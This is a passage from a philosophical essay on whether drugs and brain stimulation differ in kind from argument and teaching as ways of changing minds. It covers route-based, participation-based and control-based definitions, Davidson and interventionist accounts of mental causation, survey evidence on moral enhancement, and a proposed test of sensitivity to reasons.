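Bublitz's own proposal, in the commentary and in *Why Means Matter*, classifies influences by their route to the brain. An indirect influence is a stimulus that a person perceives through her outward senses. A direct intervention reaches the brain by a nonperceptual route, such as the bloodstream, an electrode or a magnetic field. He presents this as a technical definition, under which one intervention cannot be "more direct" than another.

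Bublitz's definition classifies all the standard examples correctly, including the slow pill, but it gives unexpected results for a few everyday influences. The host of the symposium on the Brains Blog counts her diet among the things that affect her moral faculties indirectly, but under the definition a good breakfast is a direct intervention, because most of its effect on her temper comes through the blood. Coffee is both indirect and direct, because it acts through its smell as well as through caffeine in the blood. A defender can accept these results, because a technical definition may depart from ordinary usage where the difference matters little.

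Subliminal images are harder to classify. If a shop flashes a picture of food too briefly for customers to notice, and some of them feel hungry, the influence seems indirect because the picture came in through the eyes. But one could object that a customer who noticed nothing hasn't perceived anything. Bublitz classes such influence as indirect, but distinguishes stimuli that reach conscious awareness from those that don't. Shaw also classes subliminal messages as indirect, because the recipient has to grasp a concept, if only unconsciously, which she doesn't have to do when a drug alters her neurotransmitters.

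A light flashing at certain rates can set off a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. This influence too comes in through the eyes, and she sees the light. On the bare route definition, a person who deliberately sends her a flashing image has influenced her indirectly, as a lecturer would. Yet the seizure doesn't depend on how she interprets the light, and it is much more like the effect of an electric current than that of a lecture.

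In their joint work, Bublitz and Merkel deal with this by requiring that indirect influence also pass through psychological mechanisms. Focquaert and Schermer report the requirement as mediation by "internal processes on the part of the addressee". Bublitz and Merkel tentatively explain psychological processes as those best described in terms of fear, excitement and other properties of persons, rather than in terms of neurons. The hunger that follows a subliminal picture of food probably qualifies, but the seizure doesn't, so the flashing light becomes a direct intervention. But deciding how a process is "best described" calls for judgement in a way that deciding whether an influence came "through the eyes" does not.

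The extra condition doesn't help with the opposite case. An auditory brainstem implant gives some hearing to people whose auditory nerves do not work. A microphone picks up sound, a processor turns it into electrical signals, and electrodes on the brainstem deliver them to the nerve cells there. Many users mainly gain an awareness of sound that helps with lip-reading, but some can follow speech. Suppose a friend talks one of them out of a bad investment. His words reached her brain through electrodes, so on the route definition he intervened directly, much as a surgeon does with deep brain stimulation. That is hard to believe, since she heard what he said, thought about it and could have disagreed.

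A defender can reasonably reply that the implant is now one of her outward senses, so the surgeon intervened directly when he put it in, but the friend who talks to her later does not. The defender then has to explain why this device is a sense organ and a stimulator for depression is not. Presumably the difference is that the implant lets her perceive what is going on around her and respond to it. If so, the route an influence takes always mattered because of what normally happens to influences that arrive that way.

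### The route as a rule for lawyers

Bublitz wants the distinction for law, where a rule can be useful even if it gives the wrong result in rare cases. In *Why Means Matter* he argues that the law should, with few exceptions, prohibit direct interventions into other people's minds without their consent, and should presume that indirect influence is permissible, especially when it is an exercise of free speech. He calls this a "normative—not ontological—dualism", meaning that the law would treat direct and indirect influence differently without supposing that minds and brains are different substances.

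He gives several reasons. One is that direct interventions leave people with less control, though Levy disputes this. Another is that they "misappropriate mechanisms of the brain", by which he presumably means that they use those mechanisms for something other than handling what the person perceives. He bases all this on a right to mental self-determination.

Bublitz and Merkel add a reason that concerns the influencer's interests. Thomas Douglas, in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, quotes their example of people who paint their houses or design their shops as they please, knowing that this will affect the minds of those who see the buildings. The law protects their interest in doing so and has to weigh it against the other person's interest in being left alone. The law normally protects no interest in secretly spraying someone with oxytocin, a hormone that some experimenters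 have linked to trust.

Douglas considers a moral version of this thought, on which other people's brain states lie outside one's proper sphere of influence, and raises a dilemma for it. If they lie outside because the brain is part of the body, the objection is to bodily interference and has no bearing on minds. If it is because of how the intervention changes the mind, then changing minds in that way must be wrong whoever does it, and the idea of spheres adds nothing. Douglas seems right about the wrong done to the victim, but the dilemma is a weaker objection to the legal argument, which also depends on how much freedom a prohibition would take away. A ban on persuasive shop design would remove a freedom that shopkeepers value and arguably deserve, while a ban on secret hormone sprays would remove almost no such freedom.

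The law already considers the means by which one person affects another. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, point out that a man who makes you retch by telling you a disgusting story has not infringed your right to bodily integrity, but he would have if he had done it by spiking your drink. They suspect that a right to mental integrity would work similarly, so that a persuasive argument would not infringe it even if it changed a great deal in someone's mind without her consent.

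Nobody in this debate thinks that all influence through the senses is acceptable. Douglas and Forsberg report that Bublitz and Merkel's own examples of mental interference include an online store's subliminal imagery, alongside spiked drinks and covert electrodes. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that subliminal imagery and the loot boxes in computer games (prizes with random contents) can infringe a right against mental interference, because they alter people through processes insensitive to reasons. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, an interview published by the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, Bublitz calls it "notoriously difficult" to draw clear lines between persuasion and undue influence. In unclear cases, he would look at how much control and awareness people have, whether an intervention bypasses rational thinking, and what it is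 for, but he keeps the default ban on neurointerventions without consent. So the route an influence takes determines a lawyer's starting point, and other considerations decide the cases where the route gives a poor answer.

### Needing no active participation

Focquaert and Schermer think that "direct" is the wrong word for what worries people. They distinguish active interventions, which need specific psychological or behavioural effort from the person to work, from passive ones, which work "by themselves". "Passive" describes the recipient, so a passive intervention may still be very powerful. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active because a patient who makes no effort gets little from it, while deep brain stimulation is passive. Focquaert and Schermer told Bublitz that drugs fall between the two because they generally leave more room for reflection than stimulation does.

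The effort has to be part of how the change comes about. A patient who walks five miles to the chemist makes an effort, but the pill would work just as well if someone had driven her.

Bublitz argues against the distinction by comparing a film with LSD. Suppose a state organises nationwide screenings of a movie about Yezidis who escape enslavement by the Islamic State and cross to Europe in a "floating coffin". Just by sitting and watching, many viewers change their opinions on immigration, and some begin to help refugees. Now suppose someone takes LSD, monitors the changes in herself, plays with her altered senses, thinks about questions she now sees differently, and ends up more at peace with other people. She has done more conscious mental work than the audience, yet the film counts as an indirect influence and LSD as a direct intervention.

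Focquaert and Schermer could reply that the film works only on viewers who follow the story, and that following a story is a kind of involvement even if it takes no effort. A viewer who slept through it would probably keep her old opinion, whereas LSD alters perceptions even in someone who makes no attempt to explore them. This is a reasonable defence, but it replaces effort with understanding as the test of whether an influence is active. Much advertising would then count as active, which people worried about autonomy will not welcome.

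Neurofeedback shows how far the definitions can diverge. The display of brain activity reaches the trainee through her eyes, so the influence is indirect by Bublitz's definition, even though her trainer is plainly trying to change her brain. Focquaert and Schermer put neurofeedback in the middle of their continuum. It does nothing unless she tries, but they may have placed it there because she can learn to shift the display without knowing how.

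Shaw separates participation from two features that tend to accompany it. The paper emphasizes that therapy is gradual, which gives a patient time to reflect and withdraw. But a drug could also work gradually. Shaw imagines weekly injections over several months, each slightly strengthening the recipient's capacity for empathy, with a chance to stop after every one. Indirect influence can also be sudden. A reckless driver may change his ways for good after one talk by a crash victim, and nobody would think the talk threatened his autonomy.

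People can't always reject the effects of indirect influence either. Someone may be convinced by a moral argument that his profitable plan is wrong, and wish he had never heard the argument, but he can't simply decide to stop believing its conclusion. Shaw doesn't think this makes him less autonomous, because he could have resisted the argument if he had found its grounds unpersuasive. She concludes that the important feature of moral dialogue is that it changes people by giving them good reasons, a suggestion that has its own literature.

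She also has cases of indirect influence in which the person takes little part, such as hypnosis without consent. Focquaert and Schermer accept these cases, rating hypnosis as fairly passive and subliminal suggestion as completely passive. They add that they never meant the direct/indirect distinction to coincide with the active/passive one. They hold only that direct interventions are *more likely* to be passive, and they would "rather not talk about direct and indirect anymore". Another of Shaw's cases is harder for them. A weak-willed man is deceived into believing he has taken a pill that strengthens self-control, and this false belief leads him to exert more self-control through his own effort and behave better.

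Gaus argues that active participation in one's own moral enhancement is "either rare or worthless", a dilemma he puts in the title of his commentary. Participation is supposed to protect people because they can stop an intervention by refusing to take part. But a person can meaningfully refuse only if she knows that someone is trying to improve her. If active participation requires this knowledge, it is rare, because moral education and good role models seem to work best on people who do not realise it is happening. If it does not require this knowledge, the power to refuse is worth little, because she may not know there is anything to refuse.

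Focquaert and Schermer reply that awareness is required. They deny that effective moral education is passive, because nobody acquires complex skills of moral reasoning without attention. They are surely right about attention, but Gaus's argument concerns awareness of the teacher's aim. A pupil can concentrate hard on a puzzle about promises without suspecting that her teacher hopes to make her more honest. So the first half of Gaus's dilemma still holds for much of ordinary upbringing.

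A more practical advantage of participation is that it is hard to force. In the discussion below the Brains Blog symposium, Schermer says that passive interventions are easier to impose on people, and gives this as a main reason for caution. Prison staff can inject a man against his will, but if they make him attend therapy, he still has to do the therapy himself.

### Leaving the person less control

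In his commentary, Bublitz suggests that activity matters mostly as a sign of control. If we used this to define directness, an influence would be more direct when a person has less control over whether and how it changes her.

Bublitz tests the idea on a deep brain stimulator that the patient adjusts herself. She is passive in Focquaert and Schermer's sense, since the effects set in on their own, but Bublitz thinks her autonomy is intact as long as she controls the settings. The device may even add to her control by letting her adjust mental functions that she couldn't change through effort. The problems begin when someone else controls the settings without her consent.

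This is persuasive as a point about what matters morally, but it fails as a definition of "direct". The same electrodes could deliver the same current to the same cells, and the stimulation would count as indirect while the patient adjusted it and direct once a stranger took over. Bublitz defines the word by the route an influence takes, not by control, though he claims that people generally have more control over what comes in through their senses.

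That claim runs together two sorts of control. A person may control whether an influence reaches her, or what it does to her once it has. The patient with the stimulator can turn down the current, but she has little control over what it does once it flows. Someone locked in a room with a loudspeaker can't avoid hearing an argument, but she can still reject it. In the myth of the Sirens, an indirect influence leaves a person with neither sort of control. Their song came in through the ears, and Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would be unable to resist it.

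Even the patient's control may be less than it looks. Gaus observes that when he agrees to a whole course of treatment in advance, he can be sure that the changes he is deciding on have not influenced his decision. The patient can't be sure of this, because if the current makes her cheerful and a little reckless, she will be in that state when she decides whether to turn it up. But she can undo her choice more easily than many therapy patients can. Bublitz notes that deep brain stimulation can be switched off or adjusted in minutes, while nobody can undo the effects of psychotherapy.

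Focquaert and Schermer agree that control matters, provided that it includes choosing voluntarily and endorsing the changes both before and after they happen. This broad notion may be the right one for ethics, but it makes the definition fit the standard examples even less well. A patient who freely chooses an antidepressant, knows what it will do and is glad afterwards that she took it has a lot of control in this sense, yet her pill is a standard example of a direct intervention.

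Bublitz admits that his claim about the senses rests on empirical assumptions and has exceptions. For example, viewers do not fully control their reaction to a heartbreaking story about refugees. He still thinks the system as a whole has more control over the stimuli that evolution shaped it to process, even when the processing is unconscious. This is plausible for a face or a voice, but much less so for a loot box, whose designers may have studied the same evolved responses to exploit them.

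The table applies four of the definitions to these cases, counting Focquaert and Schermer's passive interventions as direct and their active ones as indirect. It omits the definition based on aiming at the brain, because whether a case meets that definition always depends on what the influencer intends.

| Case | Fewer or faster steps | Not through the outward senses | No active participation | Less control |
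|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument, teaching, talk therapy | Varies: a remark is fast, therapy slow | Indirect | Mostly indirect; moral education disputed | Mostly indirect |
| Pill | Indirect, compared with a sight or sound | Direct | Direct | Mostly direct |
| Electrode set by a doctor | Direct | Direct | Direct | Mostly direct |
| Psychedelic patterns on a screen | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Indirect, if she can look away |
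| Subliminal image | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| Flashing light that triggers a seizure | Direct | Indirect; direct if psychological processing is also required | Direct | Direct |
| Speech through a brainstem implant | Direct | Direct, unless the implant counts as a sense | Indirect | Indirect |
| Film about refugees | Unclear | Indirect | Direct if effort is needed, indirect if understanding is enough | Mostly indirect |
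| Neurofeedback | Indirect | Indirect | In between | Mostly indirect |
| Stimulator the patient adjusts | Direct | Direct | Direct | Indirect, if control of the settings is enough |
| **Sorts the standard examples correctly?** | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| **Comes in degrees?** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

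## Whether a shared physical medium rules out a difference in kind

The physical-mediation argument doesn't depend on the difficulty of defining "direct", though that difficulty may encourage someone who doubts that there is a line between direct and indirect influence. Step 2 infers that the two are alike in kind from the fact that both change the brain through a physical chain. If that inference were sound, it would defeat even a perfectly clear definition of "direct".

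### A calculator that shows 56

Suppose someone presses 7, ×, 8 and = on a pocket calculator, and the display shows 56. The next day nobody touches the keys, but damp in the case lets current leak into the display, where it happens to light the segments that form 56. The calculator multiplied 7 by 8 only on the first day, even though electricity lit the display both times and an engineer who measured voltages at the display alone would find no difference.

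If the engineer traced the current further back, she would find a difference, but she couldn't tell which path amounts to multiplying until she also knew how the display depends on the keys. If someone had pressed 7 × 9 on the first day, the display would have shown 63, whereas the leak would have produced 56 whatever anyone pressed. Two calculators can share this dependence even if their circuits have little in common, and one bad contact can destroy it in a calculator otherwise almost identical to a working one. Sorting calculators by what they compute therefore gives different groups from sorting them by their circuits. Philosophers say that such a process has several levels of description, here voltages and numbers. Two processes can be alike at one level and differ in kind at another, so the inference in step 2 is invalid.

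The calculator example needs only the display's dependence on the keys, which would be the same if nobody were there to read it. The objection that a calculator only calculates because people read its display as numbers is partly right, since no law of physics makes a pattern of lit segments mean fifty-six, but it doesn't affect that dependence.

The example gives only limited support to people who distrust drugs. Calculating does differ in kind from malfunctioning, but that difference is not the same as the one between pressing keys and tampering with the circuit. If a calculator can't finish a sum because its battery is dying, fitting a new one interferes with the circuit without using the keys, yet it lets the calculator multiply properly. A stimulant that lets a tired student follow a proof looks more like the new battery than the damp. Even the damp could make the calculator multiply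 7 by 8 without anyone pressing a key, if it connected the contacts under 7, ×, 8 and = in the right order.

### Seeing, hallucinating and being hit on the head

The reasoning of step 2 can be tested on other pairs of cases. When a woman sees a dog, light from the dog strikes her retinas and her visual cortex changes state. When she hallucinates a dog during a fever, her visual cortex also changes state, through a physical chain that starts somewhere else. By the reasoning of step 2, seeing and hallucinating are alike in kind. The same reasoning would also make a man's losing a belief because a friend proves it false the same kind of event as his forgetting it because a falling branch hits him on the head.

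A defender might reply that seeing a dog and hallucinating one differ physically, because only seeing has a dog in its causal chain. But a lecture and a drug also differ physically. If differences in the causal chain count, step 2 fails for the cases it was meant to cover. If only the shared medium counts, the defender has to treat seeing and hallucinating as the same in kind. She could apply a different standard to each pair, but she would have to justify this on grounds other than the shared medium.

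The defender could instead accept the result and say that hallucinations are bad only because of the false beliefs they cause. But suppose the feverish woman, with her eyes shut, hallucinates a dog in the corner, and the neighbour's dog happens to be lying there. Her belief is true, but no court would accept her as a witness to the dog's whereabouts. The defender can reply that people who hallucinate are usually wrong, which is a good answer and probably the one courts would give. But this answer distinguishes seeing from hallucinating by how reliably each tracks what is there. If that counts as a difference in kind, a shared medium doesn't rule out such a difference.

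The blow to the head is less awkward for her than it looks. Most of what is wrong with hitting people is the injury. Without the pain, the damage and any other loss of memory, all that remains is a tap that removes one belief, and this is more or less the disputed pill. A defender who thinks the pill no worse than an argument can say the same of the tap without contradicting herself. What she can't easily keep is the ordinary idea that one man was right to give up his belief while the other merely lost it. She is also offering her readers an argument, presumably in the hope that they will accept its conclusion because of its premises. (She could say that she argues only because arguments are cheaper than pills, but few philosophers would want to.)

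It would be wiser for her to give up the unrestricted version of step 2.

### Reasons that are also causes

Step 2 may be appealing partly because people assume that reasons and physical causes compete. If physical causes fully explain how a lecture changed a student's mind, the reasons given in the lecture can seem to have played no part. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Donald Davidson's contemporaries were convinced in 1963 that reasons could not cause anything, and Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

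In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which he later reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson says that the reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude and a belief. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson argues that this pair of states also causes the flipping, mainly because someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. One of his examples is a person who poisons Charles and wants to spare him pain, but also wants him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning. If only one was the poisoner's reason, it is hard to see what could make it the reason except that it moved the poisoner to act.

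Davidson's account supports part of the physical-mediation argument, since it places reasons in the same network of causes as everything else. But he doesn't hold that every cause is a reason. A crack can cause a plate to break without being anybody's reason for breaking it. Davidson finds in the philosopher A. I. Melden the fear that a person whose actions have causes is only a helpless victim of them. He replies that certain states of a person make some events free and intentional actions "because they are reasons as well as causes".

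Davidson also shows how one event can have several descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's reason explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler. In the same way, a single event in a student's head might be both a release of neurotransmitter and a change of mind for a good reason. If so, learning that it was a release of neurotransmitter would leave open whether it differed in kind from the effect of a drug.

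The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* sets out a worry that critics have raised about this picture. Davidson came to hold that mental events are also physical events, and that strict laws cover them only under their physical descriptions. In that case, an event's mental properties may play no part in what it causes. Davidson himself gives the example of a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper and the resulting catastrophe reported on page 13 of another the next day. The hurricane caused the catastrophe, but nobody should look for a law about page numbers, and being reported on page 5 did nothing to bring the catastrophe about. If a belief's being a reason is like a hurricane's being reported on page 5, reasons are still a distinct class of causes, but the distinction makes no difference to what happens.

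### Changing a belief while holding the brain fixed

We need an account of what makes something a cause to judge this worry. Many philosophers now use the interventionist account, which James Woodward worked out most fully in 2003. Roughly, a cause is something one could manipulate to change the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. Setting the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, would not bring on a storm, so the reading doesn't cause storms.

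The intervention must be "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect it to work. Giving them the drug changed their recovery, but the drug did not cause it, because the effect came from their expectations and not from the drug's chemistry. Woodward's 2003 definition therefore counts X as a cause of Y only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable, except those on a path from X to Y, stays fixed.

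In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Michael Baumgartner uses this definition to argue that beliefs do not cause physical events. Let M be a belief, P the brain state on which it supervenes, and P\* a later physical event that P helps to cause, such as a muscle contraction. To show that M causes P\*, an experimenter would have to change M while holding P fixed, because P is another cause of P\*. But supervenience means that M can't change unless P changes. No such intervention is possible, so M does not cause P\*.

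Older exclusion arguments, such as Jaegwon Kim's, assume that the brain state is enough to produce the effect, and that effects seldom have two sufficient causes. Baumgartner needs neither assumption. He imagines a neuron A that makes neurons B and C fire, either of which would be enough to make neuron D fire. An experimenter could stop either B or C while keeping the other firing, so both can count as causes of D under Woodward's definition. A belief and its brain state can't both count as causes under that definition, because nobody could change the belief and leave the brain state as it was.

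One of Baumgartner's examples is a case of indirect influence. Shamus believes that speculative assets promise high profits, and his arm moves towards the phone to call his investment banker. Someone then tells him that a credit crunch has made such assets much less profitable, and his muscles relax. Telling Shamus the news necessarily changes his brain state as well as his belief. Since his brain state is another cause of his movements, the conversation fails Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the belief.

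Woodward (2011) replies to Baumgartner in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what one should hold fixed. Experimenters hold other variables fixed to rule out rival explanations, and on his view the physical base of a belief is not a rival to the belief. Similarly, someone testing whether hot bathwater scalds can't raise its temperature while keeping the motion of every molecule the same, but that doesn't show that heat is harmless.

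Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, objects to this reply. He argues that if an experiment changes two variables together, we can't tell from it which one mattered, and that calling their relation non-causal doesn't remove the problem. He also thinks the dilemma is less serious than either side believes, because most biomedical experiments compare two similar groups and don't need to hold a known list of variables fixed. One such experiment is the trial in which socially anxious patients all took escitalopram but heard different descriptions of it. It can show that the psychiatrist's words made a difference without showing whether the patients' beliefs made a difference in addition to the underlying brain states. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses Alexander Gebharter's more technical argument that the theory of causal networks,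 on which interventionism relies, supports the exclusion argument after all.

Neither Baumgartner nor Woodward threatens step 1. Shamus hears the news through his ears and his brain changes, whichever of them is right.

Baumgartner's argument gives step 2 some support. If beliefs cause nothing, then we can't say that talk works through beliefs while drugs work through chemistry, because both work through brain states alone. But Baumgartner's conclusion applies to any large-scale property that supervenes on smaller-scale causes without being identical to them, which may include multiplication in a calculator and being a hurricane. Accepting all this still doesn't show that direct and indirect influences are alike in kind, since the brain state that a conversation produces would still depend on what the speaker said, much as a calculator's display depends on which keys are pressed. A defender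 of step 2 could also avoid the problem by identifying the belief with the brain state, so that changing one would be changing the other, but then beliefs would be causes again.

If Woodward is right, beliefs can be causes, and an influence that works through a person's beliefs may differ causally from one that doesn't. Step 2 can't rule this out in advance. But the difference need not separate talk from drugs, since an antidepressant may change what a man believes about his prospects, and this belief may lead him to apply for a job.

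### Borderline cases

A defender can also argue for step 4 from intermediate cases. Suppose a woman wants to persuade a friend to sell his house. She could make the same arguments over tea, over one glass of wine, or over three. She could secretly give him a mild sedative and rely on fewer arguments, or give him a drug that makes him want to sell without her saying anything. With enough cases in between, no two adjacent cases seem to differ in kind, so the defender concludes that the first and last don't either.

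The same reasoning would prove that nobody is bald. Losing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man who loses his hairs one at a time should never become bald. Some men are bald, so the argument fails, though philosophers disagree about exactly where. A series of small steps shows at most that a line is not sharp.

Some of the cases in the series combine direct and indirect influence rather than falling between them. When the man and his friend talk over wine, the friend's arguments and the alcohol both influence him, and one can ask how much each contributed. Their acting together doesn't show that they are the same kind of influence. Neurofeedback is a better example of an intermediate case, because the trainee's effort and the change in her brain activity belong to a single process.

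On a continuum, two influences near the middle may differ only slightly in whatever matters. A law that permits one and sends people to prison for the other then needs some further justification, which might be that people need a clear rule, as they do with speed limits. If most everyday influence is near the middle, the line between direct and indirect influence would still exist, but it would help settle few arguments about advertising, nightclubs or sales talks.

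### Matching the line, and mattering

A defender who gives up the inference from step 1 to step 2 still has a strong reply. She can grant that influences differ at higher levels, then ask for one difference that both separates drugs and electrodes from argument and teaching and gives us a reason to care about the separation. Such a difference is hard to find. Whether an influence arrives through the senses sorts the standard examples, but it doesn't seem to be what we care about. Control matters more to us but fits those examples less well.

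A difference that holds only on average can justify a rule of thumb. Insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers have more accidents on average, although many of them drive well. But being young is not the same as driving badly, and a difference between direct and indirect influence that holds only on average would likewise not make the line between them principled.

However, this reply weakens the defender's argument, which began as a proof from a fact about brains and is now a challenge to name a difference. The failure of several candidates doesn't show that the next will fail, and whether a process responds to reasons is a stronger candidate than most. She can say that nobody has yet met the challenge, but this is a much weaker claim than that nobody could.

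### Leftover dualism and the surveys

She can also suggest why the line seems so obvious. Perhaps people half-believe that words address the mind while pills tamper with the brain, a remnant of dualism that survives even in people who would reject the doctrine. If so, the feeling that a pill differs in kind from a lesson would be poor evidence that it does.

Surveys of public attitudes allow a partial test. In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) asked Americans recruited online to imagine a 13-year-old who bullies another pupil and is then offered a programme to increase empathy. For some respondents, the programme was a daily pill described as based on the natural hormone oxytocin. For others, it was a daily video game. Both programmes lasted four weeks and were described as equally safe and effective. Of the 384 people who finished the survey,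 91 were excluded for failing a comprehension check, leaving 293.

Respondents answered on scales from 0 to 100 and preferred the game on every question. The table gives the gap in points and in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Question in Specker and colleagues | Game's lead over pill | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Should the bully take part? | 42 | 1.38 |
| Should the school require the bully to take part? | 45 | 1.39 |
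| Should children at risk of becoming bullies have to take part? | 27 | 0.84 |
| Should all children have to take part? | 43 | 1.33 |
| Would society be better off if everyone had to take part? | 31 | 0.82 |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39 | 1.13 |

These differences are very large for a survey in which the two programmes supposedly had the same results. Specker and colleagues call them evidence that "means matter morally", but they are only evidence that many people think so. A defender of step 5 already knew that and thinks those people are mistaken.

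Dualism would predict a gap of this sort, but so would several other explanations. Respondents weren't asked what they believed about minds and brains. The closest evidence is their written explanations of their first answer. Of the 202 reasons they gave against the programme, 68 were that one shouldn't use drugs for this, because drugs are artificial, they are the wrong remedy for bad behaviour or the child isn't ill. Another 36 were that the programme was superficial, 32 that it wouldn't work, 31 that the school should try something else first and 16 that it might be unsafe. A dualist might call a pill superficial because she thinks the trouble lies in the child's soul, but someone who isn't a dualist might say the same because the effects of many pills stop when the patient stops taking them.

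The stories described the game and the pill as equally safe, but many respondents apparently didn't believe this. People who read about the game often mentioned its safety as an advantage, while people who read about the pill mentioned safety as a worry. Support for a compulsory pill was about 13 points higher when the bully was somebody else's child. Fear of side effects can explain this difference, but dualism can't.

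The survey's example of indirect influence is a video game that trains empathy through daily repetition, and such a game need not give the child any reason to stop bullying. The respondents' preference for it therefore doesn't show that they value rational persuasion. Some of their comments do suggest this, since teaching was the response to bullying that they most often called appropriate.

Other surveys support Levy's observation that people judge direct interventions by their purpose. Fitz, Nadler and colleagues (2013), in *Public Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, ran four experiments with similar short stories and found that the public tends to accept cognitive enhancement cautiously. According to *Bottom Up Ethics*, their respondents approved more readily of restoring a lost ability than of improving a normal one, whether by drug or brain stimulation. They also preferred an enhancer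 that supported a person's effort to one that replaced it. Specker and colleagues mention an earlier survey by members of their group in which the public generally supported using drugs to change criminal behaviour if the drugs were safe. Douglas reports in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that people in a survey about nineteen traits were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

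Dualism can't explain why people care what a drug is used for, since both uses would intrude equally on a separate mind. It may still explain part of the difference in how people judge the pill and the game. A better test would measure respondents' dualist beliefs first and see whether they predict the size of that difference, or tell half the respondents that the game also changes the brain and see whether the difference shrinks.

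Even clear evidence that dualism explains the intuition that drugs and speech differ in kind would discredit only the intuition, since people sometimes reach a true belief for a bad reason. Bublitz rejects dualism and offers other grounds for treating drugs and speech differently. Anyone who denies the difference would still have to answer those arguments.

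## Sensitivity to reasons as the dividing line

Suppose a friend talks a woman out of buying a house by showing her the damp in the cellar. Her change of mind depends on the damp, because if the cellar had been dry, the friend would have had no case and she would probably have bought the house. A drug that put her off the purchase would have done so even if the cellar had been dry. Shaw came close to drawing this distinction when she concluded that moral dialogue changes people by giving them good reasons. The distinction does not depend on whether an influence arrives through the senses, so it avoids the problem that the brainstem implant raised for Bublitz's definition.

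### The test

A process is sensitive to reasons if its outcome would have differed to match had the relevant reasons been different. When the process is an influence on a mind, the outcome is the mental change it produces. The reasons relevant to a belief are mostly evidence, while those relevant to a desire or an emotion are whatever makes a thing worth wanting, fearing or being glad about.

The words "in a fitting way" exclude cases like that of a man who believes a rumour more firmly the more evidence he sees against it. His belief varies with the evidence, but in the wrong direction. A neuroscientist could discover this dependence, which is much like that of a calculator's display on its keys, but she would need to know something about evidence to say which direction is wrong. A defender of the physical-mediation argument may object that no brain scan can measure this standard, but the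 same is true of the standard that makes 56 the right answer to 7 × 8.

The test comes from the study of moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that for a person to have the control over an action that responsibility requires, the action must come from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is receptive if it lets the person recognise reasons, and reactive if it lets the person act on them. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. A weak-willed smoker may be responsible for smoking even if only a very strong reason would make him stop, but he has to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense. A driver who saw a £50 fine as a reason not to park on the pavement, but saw no reason in a £500 fine, would not meet this condition.

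They also hold the mechanism fixed when they ask what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have discussed cases such as a voter whose brain contains a hidden device that will make her vote for one candidate if she is about to choose the other. She chooses the first candidate on her own, so the device does nothing. With the device in place, she would have voted the same way whatever the reasons, but her own deliberation produced the vote, and without interference it could have led her to vote differently if the reasons had been different. The test therefore applies to the process that actually changed someone's mind, not to a backup that never came into play.

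It also matters who is sensitive to the reasons. A neuroscientist might implant beliefs with electrodes, but only after checking that they are true. If the evidence had been different, she would have implanted a different belief, so the change in her subject's mind does match the reasons. But only the neuroscientist is sensitive to them. If she had made a mistake, her subject would have believed something false just as firmly. Someone who takes an honest expert's word also relies on another person's checking, but can usually respond to signs that the expert is drunk or lying. So the test should be whether the process inside the person influenced is sensitive to reasons, including their reasons for trusting other people.

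### A spray, a coat of paint and a virus

In his 2018 chapter on changing people's motives, Douglas uses three imaginary prison cases to separate this feature from others that usually accompany it. In Calming Spray, a superintendent worried about attacks between prisoners announces that she will release a drug into the corridors. The spray is visible but has no scent, and using it is legal. It reduces extreme aggressive impulses, and violence falls. It has no other significant mental effects and no known health risks. In Calming Walls, the superintendent gets the same result, for the same length of time, by painting the corridors a soothing green. In Antiviral Spray, the drug makes prisoners with a respiratory virus less infectious but doesn't affect their symptoms or their minds.

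Douglas matches the cases so that each comparison isolates one factor. The two sprays enter the body in the same way and prevent comparable harm, so if Calming Spray seems worse, its effect on minds must be part of the reason. Douglas and Forsberg use a similar pair, in which a barista secretly puts either a mild antidepressant or an asthma drug in a customer's coffee. Calming Spray and Calming Walls have the same effect on minds, so anyone who objects only to the spray must object to the way it produces that effect. Douglas finds the walls innocuous, and he addresses his argument to readers who agree.

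Neither the spray nor the paint passes the reasons test. Suppose one prisoner's cellmate has just threatened to kill him, while another prisoner has had a quiet week. The first has a good reason to stay on edge, but the green paint would calm him just as it calms the second, and so would the spray. Douglas assumes that the paint works through a brute subconscious mechanism. He makes this assumption because some philosophers of aesthetics might say that a colour can be objectively calming and so give people a reason to feel calm. In that case, a prisoner with good taste might be responding to a reason.

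The paint also produces a mental change that does pass the test. The prisoners come to believe that the walls are green, and they would have believed the walls were white if the superintendent had chosen white. The paint causes both the belief and the calm through sight, but only the belief is sensitive to reasons. The test therefore sorts mental changes rather than their causes, since the same cause can produce changes that pass and changes that fail.

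The bioethicist John Harris objects to some drugs for moral improvement because, he says, they bypass thought and reflection. Douglas reads this as a complaint about bypassing processes that respond to reasons, and points out that the spray leaves those processes intact. It may even give them more scope, since a prisoner with weaker impulses has a better chance of governing himself by reason. So the complaint has to be about the order of events. In a class where prisoners read literature chosen to inspire empathy with victims of violence, they think about what they read and their motives change as a result. The spray changes prisoners' motives first, and the new motives then affect their thinking, but the paint works in the same order.

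### Looking for a difference between the paint and the spray

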